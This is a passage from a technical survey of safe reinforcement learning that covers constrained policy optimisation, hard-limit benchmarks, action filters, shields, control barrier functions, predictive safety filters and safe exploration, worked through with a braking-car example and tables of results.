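Cost is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall, even if it overshoots. The same three batches of drives would now move it from 0 to 2.0, 3.2 and 3.6, and it would keep rising as long as any drive contained a violation. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that this makes the result very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. A small starting value can allow unsafe behaviour, while a large one can leave the policy permanently overcautious.

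The newer methods also need some room below the budget. With a budget of zero, the unused budget in the barrier never exceeds zero, so the penalty weight is always τ and the method in effect becomes a fixed penalty. The analysis of CSPO assumes that some policy can stay strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

The problem with CPO is instead that almost every update becomes a recovery step, because a policy that sometimes violates the limit can rarely stop doing so within one small change. Wagner and colleagues prove with a small example that these steps can leave training stuck at a poor policy.

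The example has two decisions. For the car, the first could be whether to take the motorway, which earns a reward, or stay on a side road, which earns nothing. The second, which arises only on the motorway, could be whether to tailgate, which risks a violation, or keep a safe distance, which loses no reward. The best policy always takes the motorway and keeps its distance. Suppose the car starts with a 50% chance of taking the motorway and a 50% chance of tailgating once there. Its expected cost is then proportional to the chance that it does both, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

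CPO can lower this product by tailgating less or by taking the motorway less, and the largest reduction combines both. As long as the chance of tailgating is above zero, taking the motorway more often would increase the product. That chance never reaches zero, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. CPO therefore never raises the chance of taking the motorway above its initial 50%, and its return never exceeds half of what is possible, however long it trains.

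### Asking for only part of the reduction

At each update, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) works out the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fixed fraction β of it. It can use the remaining freedom to increase the return. With β at 1, every update has to reduce cost as much as possible, as in a recovery step of CPO. Wagner and colleagues used 0.75 in their main tests.

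The difference shows up in the first update of the motorway example. In a small trust region, the largest reduction might come from lowering the chance of taking the motorway to 48% and the chance of tailgating to 46%, which brings their product down from 0.25 to 0.221. With β at 0.75, the product has to fall only to about 0.228. The car can achieve this within the same trust region by tailgating 45.3% of the time and taking the motorway 50.3% of the time, so it becomes safer while taking the motorway slightly more often.

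For a neural network, the algorithm computes one step that would increase the return most and another that would reduce the cost most, then takes a weighted average of the two. It gives the cost step the smallest weight that still meets the requirement. Suppose the return step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β at 0.75, the combined step has to lower the cost by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6 and the return step 1/6.

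Wagner and colleagues prove that the idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and, with β below 1, to the highest return available at that cost. The proof applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions and assumes exact knowledge of each policy's return and cost. For the practical version, they prove only that sufficiently small steps reduce the cost and do not reduce the return unless the two goals conflict too strongly. This result also assumes exact gradients, which a learner working from sampled episodes does not have.

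### Scores with a zero budget

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks against ten comparison methods. Each method had a budget of zero and trained for 20 million steps, with five runs from different random starting points. Besides the average cost, they report two scores that suit a hard limit. The *safety probability* is the share of episodes without a violation. The *safe reward* is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

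The table shows two of the tasks, both of which use a simulated robot with two driven wheels. In Car Circle, the robot earns more reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle and has to stay within set boundaries. In Car Goal, it has to reach a target without touching scattered hazards.

| Method | Car Circle: safety probability | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Goal: safety probability | Car Goal: safe reward | Car Goal: average cost |
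|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.99 | 7.5 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.86 | 7.5 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 54 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 16 |
| CPO | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 | −0.73 | 13 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and had a far higher return. In video recordings, the CPO robot moved back and forth near the centre of the circle, where it was in little danger but received little reward. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO but committed a violation in about one in five episodes.

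On Car Goal, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and several other methods had a higher safety probability than SB-TRPO, but they barely did the task. The CPO robot tended to stay out of the area with the hazards, yet it still violated the limit in 18% of its episodes. The robot loses points for moving away from its target, so its return can be negative. The safe reward makes a policy with negative returns look slightly better than it is, because an episode with a negative return counts as zero if it includes a violation.

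The usual cost budget can be misleading, as the average costs on Car Goal show. Researchers often allow a cost of 25 per episode in Safety Gymnasium, and SB-TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO would all count as safe by that standard. Yet a quarter of TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes and a third of SB-TRPO's contained violations. SB-TRPO's average cost over all episodes was 18, so its unsafe episodes must have averaged about 53.

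A positive budget does not solve the problem, because learners tend to use the violations it allows. When Wagner and colleagues gave four of the comparison methods a budget of 15, CPO's safety probability on Car Circle fell from 0.99 to 0.54, although its safe reward rose from about 1 to 8.3. On a task where a simulated swimmer must stay within a speed limit, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001, and its safe reward stayed close to zero.

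SB-TRPO's results also depend on its settings. Raising β makes the policy safer but lowers its return, so the designer can trade one for the other. The way the algorithm estimates how good each action was can matter just as much. The scores in the table come from a version that uses the complete outcomes of its episodes. With the same β, a version that uses a learned value function instead had a safety probability of only 0.40 on Car Goal and about four times the safe reward. Raising β to 0.8 in this version increased the safety probability to 0.62. A designer would therefore have to check the safety probability again after any such change.

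### When a violation ends the episode

In the standard HASARD tasks, a violation adds to the cost and the episode continues. Tomilin and colleagues built versions with hard limits, in which a violation ends the episode or wipes out the player's progress. Touching lava, for example, is fatal. They tested PPO without a safety mechanism, PPO with a fixed penalty and PPO-Lagrangian, running each five times on the easiest level. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian's return under the usual soft limits with its results under hard ones.

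| Task | Return, soft limit | Return, hard limit | Cost, hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry weapons to a base without overloading | 7.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Collect items on platforms above lava | 42.4 | 1.15 | 12.49 |
| Collect health items, avoid poison | 36.4 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Hit distant targets, spare bystanders | 29.1 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Climb down a cave without a damaging fall | 147.2 | 194.4 | 0.65 |
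| Blow up barrels without hurting anyone | 21.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

On five of the six tasks, the player does almost nothing, and in most of them it still commits occasional violations. The fixed penalty does little better, except on the weapons task, where its return is 5.2 at a cost of 0.03. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the penalty for a risky attempt is so high that the learner stops exploring before it finds a safe way to earn points.

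The cave is different because a fall there also lowers the return. The player earns points for each bit of depth, and a damaging fall ends the episode. The other two versions of PPO jumped, collected the points for the initial drop and had returns of 37 and 38. PPO-Lagrangian took the stairs and earned about five times as much. Its average cost was 0.65, so it did sometimes fall, although Tomilin and colleagues write that it reached the bottom without falling. If each damaging fall adds 10 to the cost, as the other two methods' average cost of exactly 10 suggests, PPO-Lagrangian fell in about one episode in fifteen.

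These tests did not include CPO or SB-TRPO, so it is unclear whether those methods would cope better. Tomilin and colleagues suggest lowering the budget to zero in stages, so that the agent can first learn to earn points and then learn to do so safely. They have not tried this, but a related experiment with a soft limit is encouraging. An agent trained on three difficulty levels of the health-item task in turn had almost three times the return of one trained for the same number of steps on the hardest level, though its cost was somewhat higher.

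### What training leaves undone

Wagner and colleagues point out that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder Safety Gymnasium tasks. They suspect causes that all the methods share. In the navigation tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so a near miss and a wide berth both have zero cost. The learner also has to estimate the effect of each change from a limited number of episodes. This becomes harder as the policy gets safer, because more batches of episodes contain no violation, and the measured cost then gives the learner no reason to change anything.

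SB-TRPO also does not try to prevent violations during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they evaluate only the trained policy. For the car, even the best safety probability in the table, 0.99, would mean about ten collisions in a thousand approaches if each approach counted as an episode. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards at deployment, such as an action filter.

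## Checking and correcting each action before it is carried out

At each step, an action filter takes the measured state and the learner's proposed action, checks whether the plant could still stay within its hard limits afterwards, and passes on either that action or a different one. If the filter's model of the plant is correct, this protects the plant starting with the first training step, when the policy is still close to random.

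*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the check as a function that returns 1 for an action verified as safe and 0 for any other action. The check may reject safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one. The model it uses can therefore be much simpler than the plant, as long as it covers everything the plant might do that matters for safety.

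### The calculation for the car

The car may accelerate at a rate a over the next 0.5 s only if it can still stop afterwards. As before, x is its distance to the obstacle and v its speed. After the step, its speed is v + 0.5a and it has covered 0.5v + 0.125a. With brakes of 5 m/s², the condition is

x − 0.5v − 0.125a ≥ (v + 0.5a)²/10

At 20 m/s, the right-hand side equals 40 + 2a + 0.025a², so the condition becomes

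x − 50 ≥ 2.125a + 0.025a²

At 50 m, the left-hand side is zero and no positive acceleration passes. At 52 m it is 2, and the largest acceleration that passes is

a = (−2.125 + √(2.125² + 0.2))/0.05 ≈ 0.93 m/s²

A learner that requests 2 m/s² therefore gets 0.93. For the full request, the car would have to be at least 54.35 m away.

After the corrected step, the car is 41.9 m from the obstacle at 20.5 m/s, which is exactly its stopping distance. From then on, the filter allows only full braking. The filter prevents a collision but does not make the car drive cautiously. If the learner keeps choosing to accelerate, the car drives to the edge of its safe set and then brakes as hard as it can.

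### Removing, replacing or moving an action

An action filter can remove forbidden actions before the learner chooses, replace a forbidden action with a fixed safe one, or change it to the nearest permitted one. The table shows what each does at 20 m/s when the learner requests 2 m/s². For removal, the learner chooses from accelerations of −5, −2.5, 0 and 2 m/s². The replacement action is full braking.

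| Distance | Highest permitted acceleration | Menu after removal | After replacement | After moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 2.29 | −5, −2.5, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 52 m | 0.93 | −5, −2.5, 0 | −5 | 0.93 |
| 50 m | 0 | −5, −2.5, 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 45 m | −2.42 | −5, −2.5 | −5 | −2.42 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 39 m | none | none | no safe action | no safe action |

*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, *projection* moves an unsafe choice to the closest permitted action, and *replacement* substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. Masking is simple when there are few actions, but the filter has to know every permitted action in advance. Projection stays closest to the learner's choice but needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are "open valve A" and "start pump B". Replacement needs only one safe action. Krasowski and colleagues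 note that this action can be drawn at random from the permitted ones or come from a fail-safe controller, and that only the fail-safe controller is feasible when there is no time to work out the permitted set.

Replacement did best on average when Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods with five learning algorithms, although it looks the crudest in the table, where at 52 m it turns a request for mild acceleration into an emergency stop. Every version stayed within its hard limits. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, where a safe action is probably also a useful one more often than it is for a car that has to reach a destination.

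### Shields from a discrete model

A *shield* is an action filter that engineers compute in advance, typically from a simplified model with a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Its construction has four steps.

1. Write the limit as an automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions in which some states count as unsafe.
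2. Build a coarse model of the plant that includes every outcome the real plant could produce.
3. Treat the two together as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome the model allows. Remove the unsafe states, then every state from which the environment can force the plant into a removed one, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. In operation, permit only actions that keep the plant within the remaining states.

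For the car, the model could divide the distance into cells of 5 m and the speed into levels of 2.5 m/s, the reduction from one step of full braking. A car at 20 m/s in the cell from 60 to 65 m may be at 60 m. One step of braking would bring it to 50.6 m, but the model records only the cell from 50 to 55 m, so the next step has to be calculated from 50 m. These rounding errors add up over the eight braking steps, so the shield requires 60 m to stop from 20 m/s, although the car needs only 40 m. With cells of 1 m, the shield requires 44 m, but the model has five times as many states.

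Looking up the permitted actions during operation takes almost no time, so nearly all the computation goes into solving the game beforehand. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation depends on the limit and the coarse model, not on parts of the plant that don't affect safety. The car's route and its passengers' preferences, for example, do not make its shield larger. A shield can also enforce rules that extend over time, such as their example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

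A worst-case game does not account for how unlikely an event is. If the model includes even a one-in-a-billion chance that the brakes fail completely, no distance is safe and the shield forbids driving. Probabilistic shields, the subject of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), base their decisions on the probability of a violation instead.

*ProSh* (2025) applies the same idea without a model of the plant. It adds the remaining risk allowance to the state and uses a learned backup critic to estimate how much of that allowance an action would use. The formal guarantee therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, which is a serious condition early in training, when the critic has seen little data. For future work, the paper proposes a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy. Its theoretical results cover only deterministic plants.

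### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function of the state that is non-negative inside the safe set. For the car, it can be the spare distance:

b = x − v²/10

At 52 m and 20 m/s, b is 12 m. The filter limits how much of this the car may use up in one step:

b(next) ≥ (1 − α)·b(now), with α between 0 and 1

With α at 1, the car may use all of it at once, as in the calculation above. With α at 0.5, the car may use at most half, so the same request for 2 m/s² at 52 m becomes braking at 1.9 m/s².

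Suppose the learner's actions would hold the car at 20 m/s all the way. With α at 1, the filter does nothing until the car is 40 m away, then applies full braking. With α at 0.5, it intervenes at 50 m, and the braking rises from 2.4 to 3.6 to 4.2 m/s² over three steps. A smaller α gives a smoother ride but slows the car down earlier.

To find the corrected action, the filter minimises the squared difference from the proposed action subject to the barrier condition. In continuous time the condition often becomes especially simple. The spare distance of the car changes at a rate of −v − va/5, and the filter requires this rate to be at least −κb, where κ plays the part of α. Solving for a gives

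a ≤ 5κb/v − 5

This condition is linear in a, as it is for any plant whose rate of change depends linearly on the control input, even if the plant is otherwise nonlinear. The filter then solves a quadratic program (QP), which has a squared objective and linear conditions. Computers solve small QPs very fast, so control barrier function (CBF) filters can run in rapid control loops.

The simple formula can allow unsafe actions if the controller updates slowly, because it assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. With κ at 2 per second, the formula allows an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 52 m, but the exact limit for a half-second step is 0.93 m/s². A car that holds 1 m/s² for the whole step ends up 15 cm outside its safe set.

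A CBF filter needs equations of motion and a valid barrier function. Schoellig and colleagues explain that barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear plants and usually cover only part of the true safe set. An alternative, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, computes the safe set on a grid by working backwards from the states that break a limit. It finds nearly the whole safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, and a plant with six variables needs a trillion.

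### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks each action without computing the safe set in advance. At each step, it searches for plans of T actions that stay within every limit and end in a *terminal set*, a region in which a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. From these, it chooses a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action, and applies that first action. The proposed action therefore passes unchanged if such a plan can start with it.

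The terminal set keeps this method safe beyond the end of the plan. Once the plant has carried out the first action, the remaining T − 1 actions followed by one action of the simple controller form a valid plan for the next step. A valid plan at one step therefore guarantees a valid plan at the next, which control engineers call *recursive feasibility*.

The car's terminal set could be "standing still in front of the obstacle". From 20 m/s, a ten-step plan leaves room for one step of mild acceleration and nine of braking. A five-step plan is too short at that speed because five steps of full braking reduce the speed by only 12.5 m/s, so the filter finds no valid plan even when the obstacle is a kilometre away on an empty road. The designer can lengthen the plan, which takes more computing, or enlarge the terminal set. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for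 Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies the full safe set as the ideal terminal set. The full safe set would be easy to find for the car, since its stopping distance has a formula, but a system with such a formula hardly needs a predictive filter.

This approach goes back to *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), which replaces the exponential computation done in advance with an optimisation at every step. If the plant is linear and its limits form flat-sided regions, that optimisation is again a QP, but a larger one. For nonlinear plants, Schoellig and colleagues describe it as a nonconvex program, and solving it may take longer than the control loop allows.

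*Model predictive shielding* requires less computation because it has no optimisation problem to solve. It simulates the proposed action followed by the baseline policy, and if the simulation breaks a limit, it applies the baseline policy instead. The car calculation is an example, with full braking as the baseline policy. However, the filter also rejects actions that would be safe only if followed by something other than the baseline policy, such as steering around the obstacle.

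In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) use MPC and a mathematical model before training to determine which combinations of state and action are safe, so the control loop does no forecasting. During training and deployment, the filter only has to move each proposed action into this precomputed set. They tested it on a nonlinear laboratory machine with one degree of freedom and report successful exploration and stable learning on the physical hardware, whereas many other filters have run only in simulation. But one degree of freedom is the easiest case for a precomputed set. For the car, 100 distances, 41 speeds and 17 accelerations make about 70,000 combinations, and one more variable with 100 values would raise that to 7 million.

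*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses model predictive control (MPC) to bound the actions during training, when computing time matters less, and replaces it with a lightweight filter at deployment.

### When no action passes

At 39 m and 20 m/s, no action passes the check. A filter can be left without a permitted action because something unexpected happened, such as a pedestrian stepping out, or because the designer checked each limit separately. Suppose one limit requires that the car can still stop by braking at 5 m/s², and another rules out braking harder than 3 m/s² because a lorry is close behind. At 50 m, holding the speed satisfies both. One step later the car is at 40 m, where it can meet the first limit only by braking at 5 m/s², which violates the second. A filter that computed its safe set using both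 limits together would have started braking at 77 m.

Kushwaha and Biron list infeasibility and deadlock among the open problems of CBF filters. In a deadlock, every step is feasible but the plant makes no progress. For example, a car is stopped in front of an obstacle, the learner's proposed action is to move forward, and the nearest permitted action is to stay still. The operator sees the filter intervene at every step while the state stays the same.

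The designer has to decide beforehand what the plant does if a QP has no solution and the solver reports an error. For the car, full braking is the obvious choice. A predictive filter can also keep following its last valid plan, which helps if the solver has merely run out of time.

A slack variable makes the error go away, and this is where a hard limit can turn soft without anyone noticing. The filter now solves

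minimise (a − 2)² + λε subject to 2.125a + 0.025a² ≤ x − 50 + ε, with ε ≥ 0

where ε is the number of metres by which the car may miss its stopping condition and λ is the price per metre. At 52 m the original problem has a perfectly good solution, 0.93 m/s². But with λ at 0.5, the cheapest solution is to accelerate at 1.45 m/s² and miss the condition by 1.1 m. The solver reports success, and the car will hit the obstacle at 3.4 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step on.

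Raising the penalty weight on slack solves this up to a point. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a linear penalty with a high enough weight is *exact* in convex problems, meaning the filter uses slack only when the original problem has no solution. For the car at 52 m, a weight of 1 is just enough. But the necessary weight depends on the request. If the requested acceleration is 4 m/s², the necessary weight rises to 2.8, and a filter with a weight of 1 lets the car accelerate at 2.9 m/s². A weight tuned on a well-behaved policy can therefore be too low when the learner explores. A purely quadratic penalty, λε², is never exact, because a very small violation adds almost nothing to the objective.

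The slack is easy to record, so any value above zero on a hard limit should raise an alarm. Ideally, only soft limits have slack, and hard limits have an explicit emergency action instead.

### Wrong models and chattering commands

If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the filter still allows 0.93 m/s² at 52 m. It then applies full braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though each decision was correct according to the model. The first step of full braking reveals the error, because the model predicts that the car will slow by 2.5 m/s and it slows by only 2 m/s. This is too late to prevent the collision, unless the car has braked earlier in the drive and the filter has stored the result.

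A robust filter's condition must hold for every braking rate the designer considers possible. If the worst case is 4 m/s², the filter raises the requested braking at 52 m from 2 m/s² to 3.2 m/s², and at 20 m/s the car may hold its speed only when it is at least 60 m away. On a dry road, the car therefore starts braking 10 m earlier than necessary at every approach. According to the robot-navigation dissertation, recursive feasibility also assumes that the model's forecast is consistent with both the real plant and its sensors. An obstacle that appears from behind a corner breaks this assumption even if the brakes are perfect.

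No controller can prevent every safety violation. For example, another vehicle may ram a stationary car. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers therefore often weaken the requirement to *passive* or *legal* safety, which does not count unavoidable violations caused by others. Claims that a car is provably safe in traffic usually refer to this weaker requirement.

Commands can also *chatter*, or jump back and forth, while the plant is near a limit. Suppose fog restricts the car to 15 m/s, the learner always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the filter replaces forbidden commands with full braking. The car speeds up to 14.5 or 15 m/s, then brakes hard for one step, and repeats this every third or fourth step. It averages 13.5 m/s and makes its passengers sick. With a filter that moves the command to the nearest permitted value, the car would settle at a steady 15 m/s.

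Such a filter can still chatter when measurements are noisy. Near 52 m, an error of 1 m in the distance changes the permitted acceleration by about 0.46 m/s². With α at 0.5 in the barrier condition, the same error changes it by about half as much, so a more gradual barrier reduces both chatter and late braking. Chatter shows up as a command that keeps changing direction while the learner's request barely changes.

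### Training on the proposed or the executed action

Whenever the filter intervenes, the training data can record either the action the learner proposed or the one the car executed. At 52 m, the learner proposed 2 m/s², but the car executed 0.93 m/s², which produced the reward and the next state.

If the learner stores the proposed action, it treats the filter as part of the plant. This is consistent, since a request for 2 m/s² does have this result while the filter is on. It also suits algorithms such as PPO, which adjust the probability of the actions the policy itself drew. Recovery RL, a 2021 method that hands control to a separate recovery policy, stores the proposed action too. But at 52 m every request above 0.93 m/s² has the same outcome, so training does not favor a request of 1 over a request of 3, and the policy can drift far into the forbidden range without penalty.

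If the learner stores the executed action, 0.93 m/s², instead of the requested 2 m/s², it learns the effect of the executed action correctly. This suits algorithms that can learn from actions another controller chose. PPO cannot use such data without adjusting for the fact that its own policy may have been very unlikely to choose 0.93 m/s². The learner also gets no data on what happens after it requests 2 m/s², so its estimate for that action remains untested and may be too high.

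*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of this problem. Its Guardian moves each proposed action to the nearest permitted one and stores the executed action. When the learner estimates the value of the next state, it counts only permitted actions. Suppose that in the next state a car's policy would hold its speed with a probability of 60%, brake gently with 30% and brake fully with 10%, and that the estimated values are 300, 200 and 180. If holding the speed is forbidden, its value of 300 is a guess that no data will correct. Including it gives an average of 258. Leaving it out and rescaling the other two probabilities to 75% and 25% gives 195, which is the expected value for the car when its actions are filtered.

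Cai and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge when the value of every state and action is updated exactly. But their policy update still uses the estimated values of all actions, so the policy can keep proposing forbidden ones. They report a mean score 45% above earlier methods that combine stored data with new trials, but they tested on 26 Atari games rather than a physical system. The Guardian also needs a rule that defines which actions are safe in each state, and that rule is the difficult part for a physical plant.

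In either case the learner can come to depend on the filter. A policy whose requests have always been corrected may have learned to press the accelerator at 45 m, because nothing bad ever followed. If someone switches the filter off, or a faulty sensor disables it, the car crashes. An intervention rate that does not fall during training is a sign of this dependence, and running the policy in a simulator without the filter tests for it directly.

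A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every intervention, which Krasowski and colleagues found also improves training. The penalty gives the learner a reason to request 0.93 in the first place. For an on-policy algorithm such as PPO, it is natural to train on the proposed action and include the penalty. For algorithms that learn from stored steps, it is usually better to train on the executed action and restrict next-state values to permitted actions. Recording both actions adds little overhead and keeps the intervention rate visible.

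### Filters for plants without a model

Filters that check actions against known equations don't work for plants that nobody can model well, which are the ones where learning is most attractive. Several recent methods learn the filter, or the model behind it, from data.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a predictive filter on an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each forecast the plant's behaviour. The forecasts tend to agree where the networks have seen enough data. If one network forecasts that a car will stop after 40 m and another after 55 m, the disagreement suggests that they have seen too little data from similar situations. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter and the policy together on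 a learned model. Their filter steers the plant away from both failures and regions where the model is very uncertain. However, the networks in an ensemble can all agree on a wrong forecast. If all their data come from dry roads, for example, they can all forecast 40 m on a wet road where the car needs longer to stop.

Other methods learn the safety check itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a network assigns each state a number whose sign indicates whether the plant is expected to stay safe over the coming steps, and the filter uses this number to correct actions. Finding the nearest permitted action by optimisation takes a lot of computation for machines with many joints, so *FAITH* (2026) also trains a second network to output the corrected action directly. At first this network passes actions almost unchanged,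 and training gradually gives more weight to safety. It returns an action even when none meets the learned safety condition, so the designer has to monitor the condition separately to detect such cases. The filter's intended properties hold only up to learning errors.

Structuring a learned filter like a known algorithm can restore some certainty about its safety. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) structures the network like the successive steps of a quadratic programming (QP) solver and learns its parameters through reinforcement learning. The paper gives a safety certificate for the trained filter, but only for linear plants.

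*Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) aims to limit the probability of a violation instead of giving a yes-or-no check. It uses a *soft barrier*, a function B whose high values mean danger, the reverse of a CBF. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most η in every starting state, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If the system has a probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state, then the expected value of B, measured when the system first reaches one or at the end of the episode if it never does, is at least p. Since this expected value cannot exceed its starting level, p is at most η. For example, a starting value of 0.02 limits the chance of a violation to 2%.

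The argument is sound, but it applies to the learned model, not the plant. Wang and colleagues state that their approach gives no deterministic safety guarantee in an unknown environment, although in simulation its rates of safe episodes were clearly higher than those of methods that limit expected cost. They use the soft barrier to train the policy, not to check individual actions during operation. Their model also assumes smooth motion, which rules out collisions, footsteps and other sudden contact.

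Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, derive a shield from data with a stated confidence level. They look for a set of states in which the plant can remain for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They work backwards from the last step, where the probability is 1 for states inside the set and 0 for states outside it. For each earlier step, they take the action with the highest estimated chance of staying inside, reduced by a margin for limited data. With N at 20 and ε at 0.01, the car would have at least a 99% chance of staying within its set for the next 10 seconds.

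The result assumes that the transition probabilities can be obtained by simple weighting of known features. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as a compromise that makes the problem tractable and do not claim that real plants behave this way. The margin is also valid only for a set chosen in advance. In practice the learner alternates between collecting data inside the set and enlarging it, and uses the same data to choose each new set and to check it. A set chosen this way may pass the check partly by chance, so the repeatedly updated shield no longer has the certificate unless someone checks it separately. One way to do so is to freeze the shield and test it on new data before the learner may use the larger set.

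## Reducing exploration where the risk is high

An action filter corrects a dangerous action after the learner has proposed it. A learner can also propose fewer dangerous actions by experimenting freely only where mistakes are harmless. It can start in a small region known to be safe and enlarge it, reduce its random variation as the estimated risk rises, or blend its own action with the baseline policy's. These methods can work on plants that nobody can model exactly, but on their own they rarely guarantee that the system stays within a hard limit.

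### Enlarging a known-safe region

Suppose the car approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s with brakes of unknown strength. Its controller starts with one braking distance known to be safe, 70 m. The car brakes at that distance and stops 30 m from the obstacle, measured to within 1 m, so at least 29 m remain.

The controller can't conclude anything about later braking without an assumption about how quickly the result can change. Suppose that braking one metre later never reduces the remaining distance by more than 2 m. The car can then start braking up to 14.5 m later, at 55.5 m, without hitting the obstacle. The controller repeats the calculation after each test.

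| Test | Braking starts at | Measured distance left | Smallest possible distance left | Next test can start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 m | 30.0 m | 29.0 m | 55.5 m |
| 2 | 55.5 m | 15.5 m | 14.5 m | 48.3 m |
| 3 | 48.3 m | 8.3 m | 7.3 m | 44.6 m |
| 4 | 44.6 m | 4.6 m | 3.6 m | 42.8 m |
| 5 | 42.8 m | 2.8 m | 1.8 m | 41.9 m |

The starting point for braking approaches 41 m. The true limit is 40 m, but the controller cannot use the last metre because of measurement error. The method is safe only if its assumption is correct. If the designer assumes that each metre of delay moves the stopping point at most 0.5 m closer to the obstacle, when it really moves it 1 m closer, the controller calculates after the first test that it can wait until 12 m. It then hits the obstacle at almost 17 m/s.

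A *Gaussian process* replaces the fixed assumption with a statistical model. It predicts a result for each untested setting, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from tested settings. A setting counts as safe if even the pessimistic end of its confidence interval meets the limit. Each test narrows the intervals nearby, so more settings become available.

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published a method of this kind in 2015. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers have since used similar methods on real systems, but only for policies with a few numerical settings, such as the gains of a PID controller. Keeping track of the region is difficult because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings, and a neural network has thousands of weights.

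### Planning for every plausible model

ActSafe avoids this problem by learning how the plant moves instead of how well each policy performs. Its model gives a forecast μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. A model f of the plant is plausible if it stays close enough to the forecast everywhere:

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ k·σ(s, a)

where k depends on the desired confidence. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost is within the budget under the worst plausible model.

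The learner must start with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. For a set number of episodes, it ignores the reward and chooses the safe policy that visits the states and actions where the model is least certain. It then optimizes for reward. Exploring first matters because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe region. If braking at 70 m and at 60 m earned the same reward, a learner that optimized only for reward would have no reason to test 60 m, although that test might show that 50 m is also safe.

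As and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also calculate how many episodes are enough to find a nearly optimal policy within the region the learner can reach. This number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

Finding the worst plausible model exactly is usually too hard, so practical versions approximate it, and the proof no longer covers them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) proposes drawing a finite number of random models and requiring the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget on all of them. If at least one sampled model is close to the real plant, the reduction makes up for the remaining difference.

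The number of samples needed can be enormous. If a single sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, the learner needs 299 samples to have a 95% chance that at least one is. The chance per sample falls exponentially with the number of state variables. If it is 1% for one variable, it is one in a million for three, and the learner needs about 3 million samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large and report that far fewer samples work in practice. A learner that uses fewer may well be safe, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

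The same method replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase with a minimum requirement on uncertainty. Among the policies that pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty, the learner picks the one with the highest expected return. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it, little remains to learn and exploration ends. On a task in which a motor swings up a pendulum, this method found a good policy faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

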